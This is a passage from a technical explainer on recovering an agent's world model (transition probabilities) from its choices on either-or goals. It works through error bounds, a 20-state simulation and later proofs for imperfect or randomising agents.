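The derivation starts from the same two inequalities but replaces the binomial distribution with a normal distribution. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the probabilities the two distributions assign to "at most k" differ by at most 1/(2σ). For small δ, the required share (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) is about 1/2 − δ/4. Near the centre of a normal distribution, a small change in this share moves the cut-off by about 2.5 times as many standard deviations, so an imperfect agent can switch about 0.63δ standard deviations from the centre. One standard deviation is of order √N openings, so the displacement as a fraction of N trials is of order δ/√N.

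The other term comes from the gap between the two distributions and from the fact that openings come in whole numbers. Each contributes an uncertainty of about one opening, no matter how many trials there are, and one opening in N is 1/N. Written out, the bound is approximately

|p̂ − p| ≤ δ · √( πp(1 − p)/(8N) ) + (1/2 + √(2π))/N.

The second constant, about 3.0, is larger than necessary, though the bound still holds. Following the derivation with the stated gap of 1/(2σ) gives about 1.75, so the paper's calculation seems to omit a factor of one half.

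For the door with a thousand trials and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 0.004, whereas the general bound gives 0.015. The formula holds only when Np(1 − p) is much larger than 1, so it does not apply to the example with ten trials, where Np(1 − p) is 2.1. The faster rate also does not last if δ stays fixed above zero while N grows. The δ/√N term eventually dominates, and the error then shrinks at the same slow rate as in the general theorem, although with a much smaller constant.

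*World Models in Pieces* derives another bound by changing the goals. There the agent chooses between "exactly r openings in N pushes" and "exactly r + 1". For a failure rate below 0.5, the error is at most

1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + p(1 − p) · δ/(1 − 2δ).

With a hundred trials and δ = 0.01, this gives 0.007 for the stiff door, against 0.046 from the general bound of 2025. But the second term does not shrink as N grows. The odds of r + 1 openings against r depend almost entirely on the ratio of r to N, so a slightly wrong bet hurts the agent about as much in a long goal as in a short one. These goals therefore lack the growing penalty that makes the "at most k" goals so revealing at great depth. With a thousand trials and δ = 0.1, the newer bound is 0.027 and the older one 0.015. The newer bound is thus better for an agent that is very good at moderately long goals, and the older one for an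 agent that is moderately good at very long goals.

In the same paper's measurements at n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the 2025 bound exceeded the average error by 0.0531, compared with 0.0035 for the new bound. But n is the number of trials in the new construction and the depth in the 2025 theorem, and the comparison does not seem to convert between them. With 100 trials and the same failure rate, the 2025 bound is at most 0.0503 for any p, so it could not have exceeded the error by 0.0531. After conversion, the excess would be roughly 0.037, which is still about ten times that of the new bound, so the finding that the general bound is loose still holds.

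### What happens when one agent faces longer goals

Under the theorem, asking the same agent about longer goals would make the learned table more accurate if the agent's failure rate stayed the same. In practice, the failure rate tends to rise as the goals get longer, so longer goals may not improve accuracy.

Suppose the robot believes that the stiff door opens on 40% of pushes and otherwise reasons perfectly. With ten trials, it switches at 4. Its only mistake is to wait at k = 3, where its chance of success is 0.350 when it could have been 0.650, so its failure rate on these goals is 0.46. With a hundred trials, it switches at 40. At k = 39 it chooses an option with about a 0.021 chance of success when the alternative has a 0.979 chance, so its failure rate rises to 0.98. The estimate is 0.4 in both cases, so the true error remains 0.1, but the bound on the error rises from about 0.20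 to 0.31.

The recipe fails for this robot because its mistake about the door is fixed, and longer goals only raise the failure rate that the mistake causes. The theorem guarantees arbitrary accuracy only for an agent that keeps its failure rate below some level at every depth, which a robot with the wrong probability cannot do. "Even a failure rate of 0.99 is enough" is therefore a much stricter condition than it sounds, because holding δ at 0.99 for ever longer goals is hard.

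*World Models in Pieces* tries to turn this into a general impossibility result. It considers an agent whose chance of achieving some goal falls short of the best possible by a fraction γ, and builds a longer goal that repeats the first one N times, returning to the starting state in between. The agent's chance of achieving the longer goal is then at most (1 − γ)^N times the best policy's. An agent that falls 5% short on one task would fall more than 90% short on 45 repetitions of it. So for any δ below 1, the agent would break the bound on a deep enough goal.

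The proof is stated for deterministic policies that ignore history, and it assumes that the agent handles each repetition exactly as it handles the task alone. A goal-conditioned agent may not, because the longer goal is a different goal. An agent that used its history, fell 5% short of optimal on one short goal and was optimal on every other goal would have a failure rate of 0.05 at all depths. Such an agent would be unusual, though. When an agent fails because it is wrong about the environment, as the robot is, the same error normally affects every goal that depends on the same transition, and the repeated failures multiply.

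An experiment in the same paper supports this. Ten agents each learned a transition table from 4,000 steps of random movement in a 20-state environment and then used it to plan. A filter checked, one transition at a time, whether the agent's choices were consistent with a given failure rate δ. For δ = 0.01, 26.0% of the tested transitions passed with 25 trials, but only 3.2% passed with 400. For a looser δ of 0.15, the share fell from 53.5% to 35.0%. These drops are indirect evidence of rising failure rates, because the filter compares the agent's answers with the true probability and does not measure success directly. In Richens and colleagues' own simulation, every agent failed completely on some of the goals at every depth tested, so the theorem gives no guarantee for those agents.

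The recovered table must also be more accurate for longer goals, because small errors in each step accumulate when predicting the result of a long plan. *World Models in Pieces* includes a lemma that bounds this accumulation. If the predicted and true next-state probabilities differ by at most Δ at every step (measured as half the sum of the absolute differences over all next states), then the predicted chance of achieving a goal over n steps is off by at most nΔ. For an error of 0.02 per step and a hundred pushes, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

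The door example confirms this concern. If the questioner's estimate is 0.32, the table gives a chance of about 0.38 that the door will open at most 30 times in a hundred pushes, but the true chance is 0.55. An estimate that is good for one push can be poor for questions about a hundred, and an error bound that shrinks like 1/√n shrinks too slowly to offset plan lengths that grow like n.

### Rare, impossible and certain transitions

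The error bound gets smaller as p approaches zero, which suggests that rare transitions are the easiest to recover. In absolute terms they are. For a door so stiff that it opens once in a thousand pushes, a robot with δ = 0.5 and a hundred trials guarantees an error of at most 0.0045. But that is four and a half times the probability itself. Dividing the bound by p gives the relative error,

√( (1 − p) / (pN(1 − δ)) ),

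which grows without limit as p gets smaller. To pin down the stiff door's 0.3 to within a tenth of its value, the theorem requires about 470 trials at δ = 0.5. For the one-in-a-thousand door it requires about 200,000.

The looseness of the bound explains only part of this. Even an optimal robot will immediately accept "no openings in a hundred pushes" if that claim has at least an even chance of being true, which it does for any p up to about 0.0069. Every door in that range gets an estimate of zero. The one-in-a-thousand door can be distinguished from a jammed one only once the number of trials reaches 693, when at least one opening becomes more likely than none.

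Richens and colleagues conclude that for any finite goal depth there can be low-probability transitions that the agent does not have to learn. They find this intuitive, since an agent with a limited horizon needs only a sparse model that covers the common transitions, while higher success rates or longer horizons require finer resolution. Someone who recovers a transition table to look for unlikely but disastrous outcomes may therefore find zeros for those outcomes.

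For transitions that are impossible or certain, the bound is zero and the estimate k*/N is exact, even if the agent is far from optimal. If a transition is impossible, "more than k successes" can't be achieved, so any agent with δ below 1 must choose "at most k successes" at k = 0, and the estimate is 0. If a transition always happens, "at most k successes" can't be achieved until k reaches N, so the agent switches there and the estimate is 1.

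The algorithm returns the right answer for an impossible transition, but the questioner sees only the estimate and can't tell from it that the transition is impossible. A sufficiently rare transition also produces a switching point of zero. With a hundred trials and δ = 0.5, a switching point of zero is compatible with any probability up to about 1.1%.

### Goals of depth one

The formula has n − 1 in the denominator, so it gives no bound for agents that are competent only at goals of depth one. Such agents may not need to know the transition probabilities, or the proof may just fail to extract them. Richens and colleagues settle the question for one important class of these agents with a second theorem.

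Theorem 2 concerns myopic agents, whose goals depend only on the state immediately after their first action. Each goal has the form "at the next step, be in one of these states", and joining several goals with "or" just makes the list of acceptable states longer. An optimal myopic agent picks the action most likely to reach a state on the list. The theorem states that even if we know which action the agent picks for every such goal, any single transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

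The proof uses an environment in which the action makes no difference, so pushing and waiting have the same effect on the door. Every action is then equally good for every goal, so any policy is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. Any set of answers a questioner collects therefore fits both an environment in which the door opens with probability 0.01 and one in which it opens with probability 0.99. No procedure can tell these environments apart, because the policy is the same in both.

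The extra depth of an either-or goal lets the questioner compare two outcomes of the same push, "opens" and "stays shut", because the robot's first action is only a signal. The probabilities of these outcomes add up to 1, so learning which is larger shows whether p is above or below one half. A myopic robot's action both expresses its choice and brings about the outcome, so the questioner can only compare pushing with waiting. The outcome's probabilities under those two actions need not add up to 1, so comparing them doesn't place p above or below a fixed value.

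Myopic choices still carry information about the environment. If a robot in front of the shut door is told to have it open at the next step and it pushes, then pushing is at least as likely to open the door as waiting. With more than two actions, the policy identifies a best action for each list of next states, but not how the others rank. This is compatible with Theorem 2, because an inequality between two unknown probabilities does not limit either of them alone. If the questioner learned from another source that waiting opens the door 20% of the time, the robot's push would show that pushing does so at least 20% of the time.

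The theorem also leaves out the other depth-one goals, which require something to happen "eventually". It applies to agents that look one step ahead, and shows that they can be optimal at everything they are asked to do while their behaviour reveals only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

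## The simulation: recovering a 20-state environment

Richens and colleagues also ran a simulation with agents that break the condition of Theorem 1 but do well on average. They measured how close the recovered transition table was to the true one.

### The environment and the agents

The environment has 20 states and 5 actions, with randomly generated transition probabilities. Each state-action pair can lead to at most five states. This limit is meant to make navigation a real task, in which some fixed rules of behaviour never reach every state. The full transition table has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries, of which at most 500 are above zero.

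Each agent first took random actions for a fixed number of steps. Richens and colleagues trained ten agents at each of eleven lengths, 110 in all. The lengths were 500 steps and every multiple of 1,000 up to 10,000. Agents trained for the same length differed only in the random steps they took. Since there are 100 combinations of state and action, an agent tries each about five times in 500 steps and about a hundred times in 10,000.

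Each agent built an explicit transition model from this experience and used it to plan whenever it received a goal. The conference poster introduces the experiment as a way to apply the results "to real agents", which is somewhat overstated because these agents contained a transition model by design. The recovery procedure had no access to that model and used only the agents' first actions. The simulation therefore tests how well a model known to be present can be recovered from an agent's choices.

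### Algorithm 2

The poster lists Algorithm 1 as the procedure, but according to the paper the experiment used a simplified version, Algorithm 2. The goals in Algorithm 1 are far too long to write down for hundreds of trials. Each goal in Algorithm 2 has only two sequences, one of all successes and one of all failures.

At the stiff door, the questioner first asks about a single trial, with "push" standing for an opening and "wait" for a failure. An optimal robot waits, so the questioner learns that p is below one half.

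The questioner then fixes a long run of the likelier outcome, here N failures in a row, and sets it against a short run of k openings in a row. ("In a row" refers to consecutive trials. The robot still has to wait for an open door to swing shut before the next one.) The questioner starts at k = 1 and raises k until the robot gives up on the openings. With N = 10, the odds are as follows:

| k | Chance of k openings in a row | Chance of ten failures in a row | Optimal first action |
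|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3000 | 0.0282 | push |
| 2 | 0.0900 | 0.0282 | push |
| 3 | 0.0270 | 0.0282 | wait |

The switch comes at k = 3. Two openings in a row are likelier than ten failures and three are less likely, so the break-even point lies between 2 and 3. Algorithm 2 takes the middle, 2.5, and solves

p^2.5 = (1 − p)^10,

which gives p ≈ 0.275. The true value is 0.3. Any door that opens on between about 24.5% and 30.2% of pushes would produce the same switch, and the stiff door happens to be near the top of that range. If the first question had shown that p was above one half, the two outcomes would have swapped roles, with a run of N openings against k failures.

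The paper's pseudocode contains errors. Both sequences begin with the same action, so the first action would not show which sequence the agent had chosen, and the longer runs refer to labels the pseudocode never defines. The account above instead follows the paper's written description, in which the agent takes a if it believes n successes in a row are more likely than m failures in a row, and otherwise takes b.

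Algorithm 2 makes the goals much shorter. Its goal at k = 3 contains 28 sub-goals, while the Algorithm 1 goal with the same number of trials contains 21,504. Even with N = 600, no Algorithm 2 goal has more than 2,402 sub-goals.

Richens and colleagues note that the simpler method has weaker error bounds. For example, it overestimates the probability of transitions that never happen. The agent refuses a goal that requires even one success, so k = 1, and solving the equation with k − 1/2 gives an estimate of 0.106 instead of 0 for N = 10. For N = 600 the estimate is 0.0045, which is harmless for most purposes.

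Another weakness is that the goals become almost impossible to achieve. In Algorithm 1, one of the two claims always has at least an even chance. In Algorithm 2, the run of failures at the stiff door has a chance of about 3% for N = 10, one in 56 million for N = 50, and one in 10^93 for N = 600. An agent's shortfall is still well defined, and the experimenters could calculate it because they had built the environment, but nobody could measure it by watching the agent try. A planner can handle such goals by multiplying probabilities. But an agent that learned by trial and error would almost never succeed at one, so it would get no feedback on whether it had chosen the better side.

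### How accurate the recovered tables were

Richens and colleagues ran Algorithm 2 on every agent at ten values, from 10 to 600, of what they call the maximum goal depth. In the procedure, however, these values seem to be N, the length of the longer run. If so, the goals are between 21 and 1,201 sub-goals deep.

The following table gives the mean absolute error of the recovered probabilities for some of the settings, averaged over the ten agents.

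| N | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.137 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.108 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.106 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.104 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Each state and action has at most five possible outcomes, so the average probability of a possible outcome is at least 0.2. An error of 0.155 is therefore large, and one of 0.031 is fairly small.

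The paper describes these figures as averages over all combinations of state, action and next state, but that can't be quite right. The 20 true probabilities for a given state and action add up to 1, and with long goals the 20 estimates should also add up to about 1. The absolute differences between the estimates and the true probabilities can then add up to little more than 2, so their average over 20 next states can't be much above 0.1. The reported errors of 0.155 suggest that the average covers only transitions that can happen.

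The paper's headline result is that the error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed at or below 0.04. Richens and colleagues estimated this depth for each agent by fitting a line. Agents with more training reached greater depths and gave more accurate tables. Richens and colleagues note that the error bound in Theorem 1 shrinks at the same rate. They also compared agents at a fixed depth of 50 and found that agents with lower average regret had lower error.

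The matching rates support the theorem less than they appear to. The theorem's square root comes from the spread of the binomial distribution, which the goals of Algorithm 2 do not involve. Cifuentes later proved an error bound that shrinks faster, as log n/n, for goals that compare a run of successes with a run of failures, provided the agent's worst-case failure rate is below one half.

A rough calculation suggests another source for the square root. If a planner's belief about the door is wrong by a small amount ε, its switching point is off by an amount proportional to Nε. As long as that amount is less than one, the chance that the planner gets at least one question wrong is proportional to Nε, and so is the typical regret from a wrong answer. The number of questions is proportional to N, so the average regret is proportional to (Nε)²/N, or Nε². Holding this at 0.04 makes ε proportional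 to 1/√N. On this account, the observed rate follows from how planners with slightly wrong models lose on these particular goals, not from Theorem 1.

### Why longer goals stop helping

The 1/√n curve compares agents with different amounts of training. For any one training length, the error soon stops falling as N increases. Between N = 10 and N = 600, the error falls only from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents trained for 500 steps. For those trained for 10,000 steps, it falls from 0.066 to 0.031, reaching the lower value by N = 200.

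The likely reason is that the procedure has converged on the agent's own imperfect model. This is an inference, but the design strongly supports it. The robot that wrongly believes the stiff door opens on 40% of pushes would switch at k = 6 with N = 10, and Algorithm 2 would return 0.398. Longer goals would not bring the estimate closer to the true rate of 0.3.

The reported numbers also fit. If an agent only counts how often each outcome follows each action, we can calculate the expected error of its counts. The next table assumes five equally likely outcomes and training steps spread evenly over all states and actions. Neither assumption is exactly true.

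| Training steps | Tries per state and action | Expected error from counting | Error of the recovered table, N = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.131 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.070 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

The two columns are almost the same from 2,000 training steps upwards. With less training, the recovered tables are somewhat worse than the calculation predicts, perhaps because some agents had barely tried some actions. At large N, almost all of the remaining error therefore seems to come from the agent rather than the recovery procedure.

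The procedure recovered the agent's model nearly intact from first actions alone. However, the experimenters could have obtained everything it recovered by copying the agent's table directly.

### Total failure on some goals

For every training length and every goal depth, Richens and colleagues found goals on which the agents' regret was 1. Theorem 1 therefore guaranteed nothing about any of the recovered tables, but the tables were still fairly accurate.

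A decent agent could fail this badly. A robot that pushes the stiff door five times in training has about a 17% chance of never seeing it open. If so, it models the door as jammed. Given a choice between betting on one opening and betting on a hundred failures in a row, it picks the failures, which have a chance of about 3 in 10^16, over the opening, which has a chance of 0.3. Its shortfall on this goal is therefore almost exactly 1. The mistake affects only the entries for pushing the shut door. The robot's other entries may be fine, so an average over the whole table will hardly change, but this one mistake voids the theorem's guarantee for every entry.

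The simulation is therefore evidence that the procedure can still work well on average when the worst case is as bad as possible. This matters in practice because a bound on the worst case over all goals is the assumption that real agents are least likely to meet. However, a mean error of 0.031 could include a few entries that are badly wrong, and the published spread of about 0.002 describes differences between agents, not between entries. These results therefore don't show whether the estimate for any particular transition is good.

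The simulation also tested only agents that planned perfectly but had inaccurate models because their data was limited. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might instead have a good model and use it badly, in which case the procedure could underestimate what the agent knows. They reply that the procedure worked well in the simulation even at δ = 1, but this doesn't fully address the concern because none of the simulated agents planned badly.

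The simulation also provides no direct evidence about the dispute between model-based and model-free learning. That would require an agent that was not given a model, such as a neural network trained only to reach goals. The experiment used only one small environment, where a complete table of transitions is easy to write down, and it is unclear how the results would change in a larger one.

### Later uses of the procedure

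No one seems to have independently replicated the simulation as of October 2026, and its code does not appear to be public. *World Models in Pieces* reports the only later experiment that recovers transition probabilities from choices, using the modified goals described earlier ("exactly r openings" against "exactly r + 1"). Its agents also plan with an explicit model, so the experiment shares the main limitation of the 2025 design.

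In *World Models in Pieces*, the "certified" transitions, those that passed the filter, had much smaller errors than the rest. This is nearly true by definition, since the filter uses the true probability to remove cases where the agent's answers imply a different one. *World Models in Pieces* suggests taking reference values for these probabilities from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements. An examiner who has those values does not need to study the agent to learn how the environment works, but may still want to know where the agent's model agrees with the environment.

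The more interesting test used a maze with 625 states, which the agent had explored for 30,000 random steps. The researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and reached the door, but it repeatedly hit walls and got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. So in this maze, the filter separated places where the agent's plans worked from places where they didn't, though the researchers had placed the objects to show that contrast.

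The paper also briefly reports results for a 100 × 100 maze and for a setting based on Atari games. In the Atari setting, the mean error at the strictest filter setting rises from 0.028 for n = 10 to 0.053 for n = 100, which is puzzling because the error of certified transitions in the 20-state environment fell as n grew. The 0.053 figure is also about seven times the bound in the paper's theorem for a certified transition, so it presumably measures something else.

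The obvious next experiment would use trained agents. Richens and colleagues propose running Algorithm 1 or a variant on several existing systems that can follow new goals in linear temporal logic without further training. Nobody seems to have published such a test. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers transition models from agents trained without one, but it uses the agents' numerical estimates of future reward instead of their choices.

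## Later proofs: agents that randomise, fail on some goals or face simpler goals

Unlike the agents of Theorem 1, many trained agents choose their actions at random, and nearly all fail completely on at least one goal. Proofs published in 2026 allow for one or both of these differences, and some also require competence on a smaller set of goals. Each relaxation weakens the result, usually through a larger error or a narrower claim about the agent.

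### Agents that choose at random

A random policy answers an either-or goal with two probabilities, one for each marker. Cifuentes keeps the goals of Algorithm 1 and looks at which marker the agent is likelier to take. His Theorem 2 states that if the agent's failure rate δ is below one half, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N,

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). The error shrinks as 1/√N, the same rate as in the general bound for deterministic agents.

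The proof limits how often a competent agent can bet wrongly. Suppose that an agent that always took the worse marker at some threshold would fall short of the best policy by a fraction D. An agent that takes the worse marker with probability w then falls short by at least wD, so its failure rate caps w at δ/D. For the stiff door with ten pushes and δ = 0.2, the caps are as follows:

| Threshold k | Better marker | Shortfall D from always taking the other | Highest permitted probability of the other |
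|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wait | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| 1 | wait | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 2 | wait | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 3 | push | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 4 | push | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The marker the robot picks more often is the right one at every threshold except possibly k = 2, so its switching point is 2 or 3. A deterministic robot with the same failure rate would have to switch at 3, because always taking the worse marker loses more than 0.2 at every threshold.

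The same reasoning gives a quick estimate of how much randomness weakens the bound. If an agent takes the worse marker at least half the time, D can be at most 2δ. Someone who records only the more likely marker can therefore treat a random agent with failure rate δ as a deterministic agent with failure rate 2δ. The 2025 bound then becomes √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − 2δ)) ). Cifuentes's exponential inequality gives a better bound than this when δ is close to one half and a worse one when δ is small.

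For the stiff door with a hundred pushes and δ = 0.2, the 2025 bound is 0.051 for a deterministic robot. Doubling δ to allow for randomness raises it to 0.059, and Cifuentes's formula gives 0.081, so most of the increase comes from the inequality he uses rather than from the randomness. By the exact binomial probabilities, a deterministic robot could switch anywhere from 29 to 31, an error in k*/N of at most 0.01, and a random one anywhere from 28 to 31, an error of at most 0.02.

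As δ approaches one half, L grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. This is because the coin-tossing robot's choices reveal nothing, yet it still gets at least half the best chance on every one of these goals, since D is never more than 1.

No family of goals can avoid the restriction, although Cifuentes attributes it to his use of goals with two options. Suppose a robot tosses a coin before each task. If it lands heads, the robot follows the best policy for a door that opens on 30% of pushes, and if it lands tails, the best policy for a door that opens on 60%. At either door the robot follows the right policy half the time, so its failure rate is at most 0.5 on every goal, however deep or wide. Its policy is the same at both doors, so nobody can tell from the policy which door it faces. (A policy that makes a new random choice at each step can reproduce this behaviour exactly,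 because its past actions show how likely each result of the toss was.) A robot that chooses with equal probability among the best policies for ten different doors has a failure rate of at most 0.9 at each of them.

Richens and colleagues claim that success at long goals implies an accurate model even when the failure rate is high, but this depends on the agent being deterministic. For example, a robot that bets wrongly with probability 0.6 and otherwise acts perfectly never falls short of the best possible success probability by more than 0.6, however many trials the goal contains.

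Cifuentes concludes that agents cannot avoid learning their environment by randomising, which is right for failure rates below one half. He compares the weaker result for random agents with testing whether a number is prime, where a well-known randomised test relies on simpler mathematics than the deterministic one. The comparison is loose, since the randomised test can be made almost always right, while the robot that randomises between two doors succeeds less often because of its ignorance.

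Theorem 2 also requires more access to the agent than before, because it assumes that the questioner knows which marker the agent is more likely to take. If the agent is a neural network that outputs probabilities, one query is enough to find out. If the questioner sees only the sampled action, they have to repeat each goal many times, and the results are again subject to sampling noise.

### Agents that fail completely on some goals

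Nayebi also allows random policies, and his Theorem 1 replaces the worst-case failure rate with average regret. He averages over one either-or goal for every combination of state, action, next state and threshold. In an environment the size of the 2025 simulation, with 20 states and 5 actions, a hundred trials give 202,000 such goals. An examiner could estimate the average from a random sample of them, whereas no sample can rule out a total failure somewhere else. (Working out the shortfall on a goal still requires the best achievable chance, which depends on the probability that the examiner wants to know.)

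An average permits a complete failure at a single threshold, and this could ruin Cifuentes's way of reading the answers. His estimate comes from the last threshold at which the agent is at least as likely to bet on "more than k" as on "at most k". With a hundred pushes at the stiff door, one bad answer at k = 99 would move that estimate from about 0.3 to 0.99. Nayebi instead adds up the probabilities of betting on "more than k" over all thresholds:

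p̂ = (1/N) · [ Σ P(the agent bets on "more than k") − 1/2 ], with k running from 0 to N.

For an optimal agent, each probability in the sum is 1 below the median and 0 at or above it, so the sum equals the median. A bad answer at one threshold now moves the estimate by at most 1/N. Nayebi sets estimates below 0 to 0 and estimates above 1 to 1.

Nayebi's summed estimate has its own weakness, because a small, even rate of random error pulls it towards one half. Suppose a robot takes the worse marker with probability 0.1 at every threshold. With a hundred pushes, its probabilities add up to 34.1, which gives an estimate of 0.336 for the stiff door. A majority rule uses only the likelier marker at each threshold, so it still gives the correct switching point of 30.

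The proof uses the relation between shortfall and wrong bets described above, which Nayebi states as a lemma. The relation is no help where the two claims are almost equally likely, because a wrong bet costs next to nothing there. He therefore picks a margin γ between 0 and 1/2. At thresholds where the likelier claim has a chance below 1/2 + γ, he assumes the worst, that the agent always bets wrongly. Only about √N of the N + 1 thresholds are of this kind, because the number of openings scatters around its mean by about √N. At every other threshold, a wrong bet costs at least c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), so the probability of a wrong bet is at most the shortfall divided by c. Adding everything up gives

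average error ≤ t/√N + δ̄/c + terms of order 1/N,

where δ̄ is the average regret and t = √( (1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ) ).

With γ = 1/4 and an average regret of 0.04, t/√N falls from 0.173 at a hundred trials to 0.017 at ten thousand, while the regret term δ̄/c stays at 0.06. Moving the margin closer to 1/2 lowers the regret term towards 0.04, but never below it, and increases t.

A better proof could not remove that floor. An agent in the 20-state environment might be right about all but 20 of the 2,000 transitions. Those 20 are impossible, but the agent always bets that they will happen. Its regret is 1 on every goal that tests them, so its average regret is about 0.01. The estimates for these transitions are 1 instead of 0, which alone adds 0.01 to the average error. Longer goals change neither figure. An average error of 0.04 could likewise mean that one entry in 25 is completely wrong.

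Average regret does have an advantage for agents that are slightly wrong, such as the robot that believes the stiff door opens on 40% of pushes. Its failure rate climbs towards 1 as the goals get longer, but its regret averaged over all thresholds is only 0.042 with ten trials and 0.073 with a hundred. As the number of trials grows, the average approaches 0.1, the size of the robot's error about the door, because the robot bets wrongly at about a tenth of the thresholds and its regret for each wrong bet is close to 1. The regret term therefore measures a real mistake in the agent's model, which no goal depth could remove.

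*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) handles occasional failure differently. Its agent is deterministic, and on any goal its regret may exceed a limit ζ with probability up to β, independently of what it does on other goals. (The paper writes δ for β.) Regret here is the best achievable chance of achieving the goal minus the agent's chance, whereas the 2025 definition measures the shortfall as a fraction of the best chance.

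Since any answer may now be wrong, the agent can go back and forth between the markers over a wide range of thresholds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore choose the switching point that disagrees with the fewest answers. To drag it Δ places beyond the range that ζ permits, wrong answers would have to be at least as common as right ones over a stretch of Δ or more neighbouring thresholds. If the errors are independent and β is below one half, the probability of such a stretch falls exponentially with Δ. The theorem states that the error exceeds φ + ε with probability at most

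ρ^(Nε) / (1 − ρ), where φ = ½ · √( (1 + ζ)/(N(1 − ζ)) ) and ρ = 2√( β(1 − β) ).

With a hundred trials, ζ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the error exceeds 0.161 with probability at most 1.5%. With a thousand trials the same probability applies to an error of 0.029. (The proof bounds errors in each direction separately, so both percentages should probably be doubled.)

Unlike Nayebi's bound, this one shrinks to zero, because it assumes that errors are independent. With a hundred trials, the robot that believes the door's probability is 40% bets wrongly at every threshold from 30 to 39, and nine of those ten bets break the limit of 0.2. If its errors were independent with β = 0.1, the chance of nine in a row would be one in a billion. Its mistaken belief produces such a run every time, and the best-fitting switching point is then 40. Nayebi's assumption is more realistic for agents that fail because their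 models are wrong, since it allows errors to cluster on a few transitions.

The model that Khetarpal and colleagues recover is also partial. It covers only "afforded" actions, which reliably have their intended effect in a given state, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. In their experiments, a language model listed such actions for a simulated robot arm and predicted the results. With three blocks, a search restricted to the listed actions found a reward after 2.75 simulations on average, while an unrestricted search found none in the four simulations it was allowed. These results support using partial models in planning, but they do not test the recovery theorem, because the experimenters obtained the model by prompting the language model directly.

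### Simpler goals

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to some depth, and even the door example has an enormous number of these goals. A sub-goal there combines one of 16 sets of state-action pairs with one of three time operators, which makes 48 sub-goals and 110,592 sequences of three. Any selection of these sequences joined with "or" is a goal, so there are about 2^110,592 goals of depth 3, a number with more than 33,000 digits. Many of these goals are trivial or equivalent to one another, but it is still hard to believe that any real agent is competent at all of them.

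Richens and colleagues reply that their proof uses only about N goals for each transition, which answers the objection logically. But the proof then assumes that the agent is competent at a short list of unusual bets, and general ability is only indirect evidence of that competence.

Cifuentes's Theorem 4 weakens the premise by assuming competence only at goals of width two. The door has about six billion such goals at depth 3, and their number grows exponentially with depth rather than doubly exponentially. The goals he uses have two alternatives, a run of r successes or a run of N failures, much as in Algorithm 2, so their length grows in proportion to N. He proves an error of order log N/N with these goals for deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half.

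The argument is easiest to follow for an optimal agent. The best achievable chances of the two runs are p^r and (1 − p)^N, so the agent bets on the successes when p^r is the larger. Taking logarithms turns this condition into

r/N ≤ log(1 − p) / log p.

Let A denote the ratio on the right. The questioner raises r one step at a time to find two neighbouring multiples of 1/N with A between them. As in Algorithm 2, an opening question has already shown whether p is above or below one half. A rises steadily with p, so a narrow range for A gives a narrow range for p. For the stiff door, A is about 0.296. With N = 100, an optimal robot bets on 29 openings in a row but not on 30, which places p between 0.297 and 0.302.

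The logarithm in the error comes from rare transitions. If p is small enough, the agent prefers N failures in a row even to a single success, and the questioner can only estimate p as zero. With N = 100, this happens for every door that opens on fewer than about 3.3% of pushes. With the same number of trials, the "at most k" goals give an estimate of zero only up to about 0.7%. They are also better in general for an optimal agent, because their error is never more than 1/N.

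The newer goals work better when the agent is imperfect. In the "at most k" goals, the odds change slowly near the median, so the agent can switch too early or too late by a number of thresholds that grows like √N. In the newer goals, each extra success multiplies the run's probability by p. At the stiff door, each extra opening cuts that probability to 30% of what it was, and a robot with a failure rate of 0.49 will not bet on a run that is only about half as likely as the alternative. Its break-even point can therefore be off by only about 0.56 of an opening, whatever N is. Dividing this fixed amount by N gives an error that shrinks like 1/N, much faster than 1/√N.

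For failure rates above zero, Cifuentes lets r run up to 3N. The opening question then shows only that p is at most 2/3, and A can be as large as 2.7. Some constants in his printed proof are slightly too small, but this does not affect the rate. He believes the restriction to failure rates below one half is a convenience here and that the technique probably works for any δ. This is plausible for a deterministic agent, since at δ = 0.9 the displacement at the stiff door is still less than two openings. Reading the likelier marker and doubling δ, as before, would also extend the result to agents that randomise and have failure rates below one half.

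The smaller set of goals comes with a stricter standard for each one. At the stiff door with N = 100, the decisive comparison is between 29 openings in a row, with a chance of about 7 in 10^16, and 100 failures in a row, with a chance of about 3 in 10^16. Choosing the less likely run counts as a shortfall of more than half. Khetarpal and colleagues instead measure the difference between the chances. By that measure the shortfall is less than 10^−15, and any behaviour would pass. Theorem 4 therefore depends on measuring failure as a fraction of the best chance, even when success is practically impossible.

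### A single reward

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object that the goals used in these proofs are unnatural, because being good at them amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. They study an agent that maximises a single reward instead.

They prove the result mentioned earlier, that such an agent's policy provides exactly log₂ m bits of information per state, where m is the number of actions. They assume that every possible transition table is equally likely at the start, and that the policy is deterministic, depends only on the current state and is optimal for a reward that differs between at least two states. The result holds whether the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed period, discounts later ones or maximises the long-run average.

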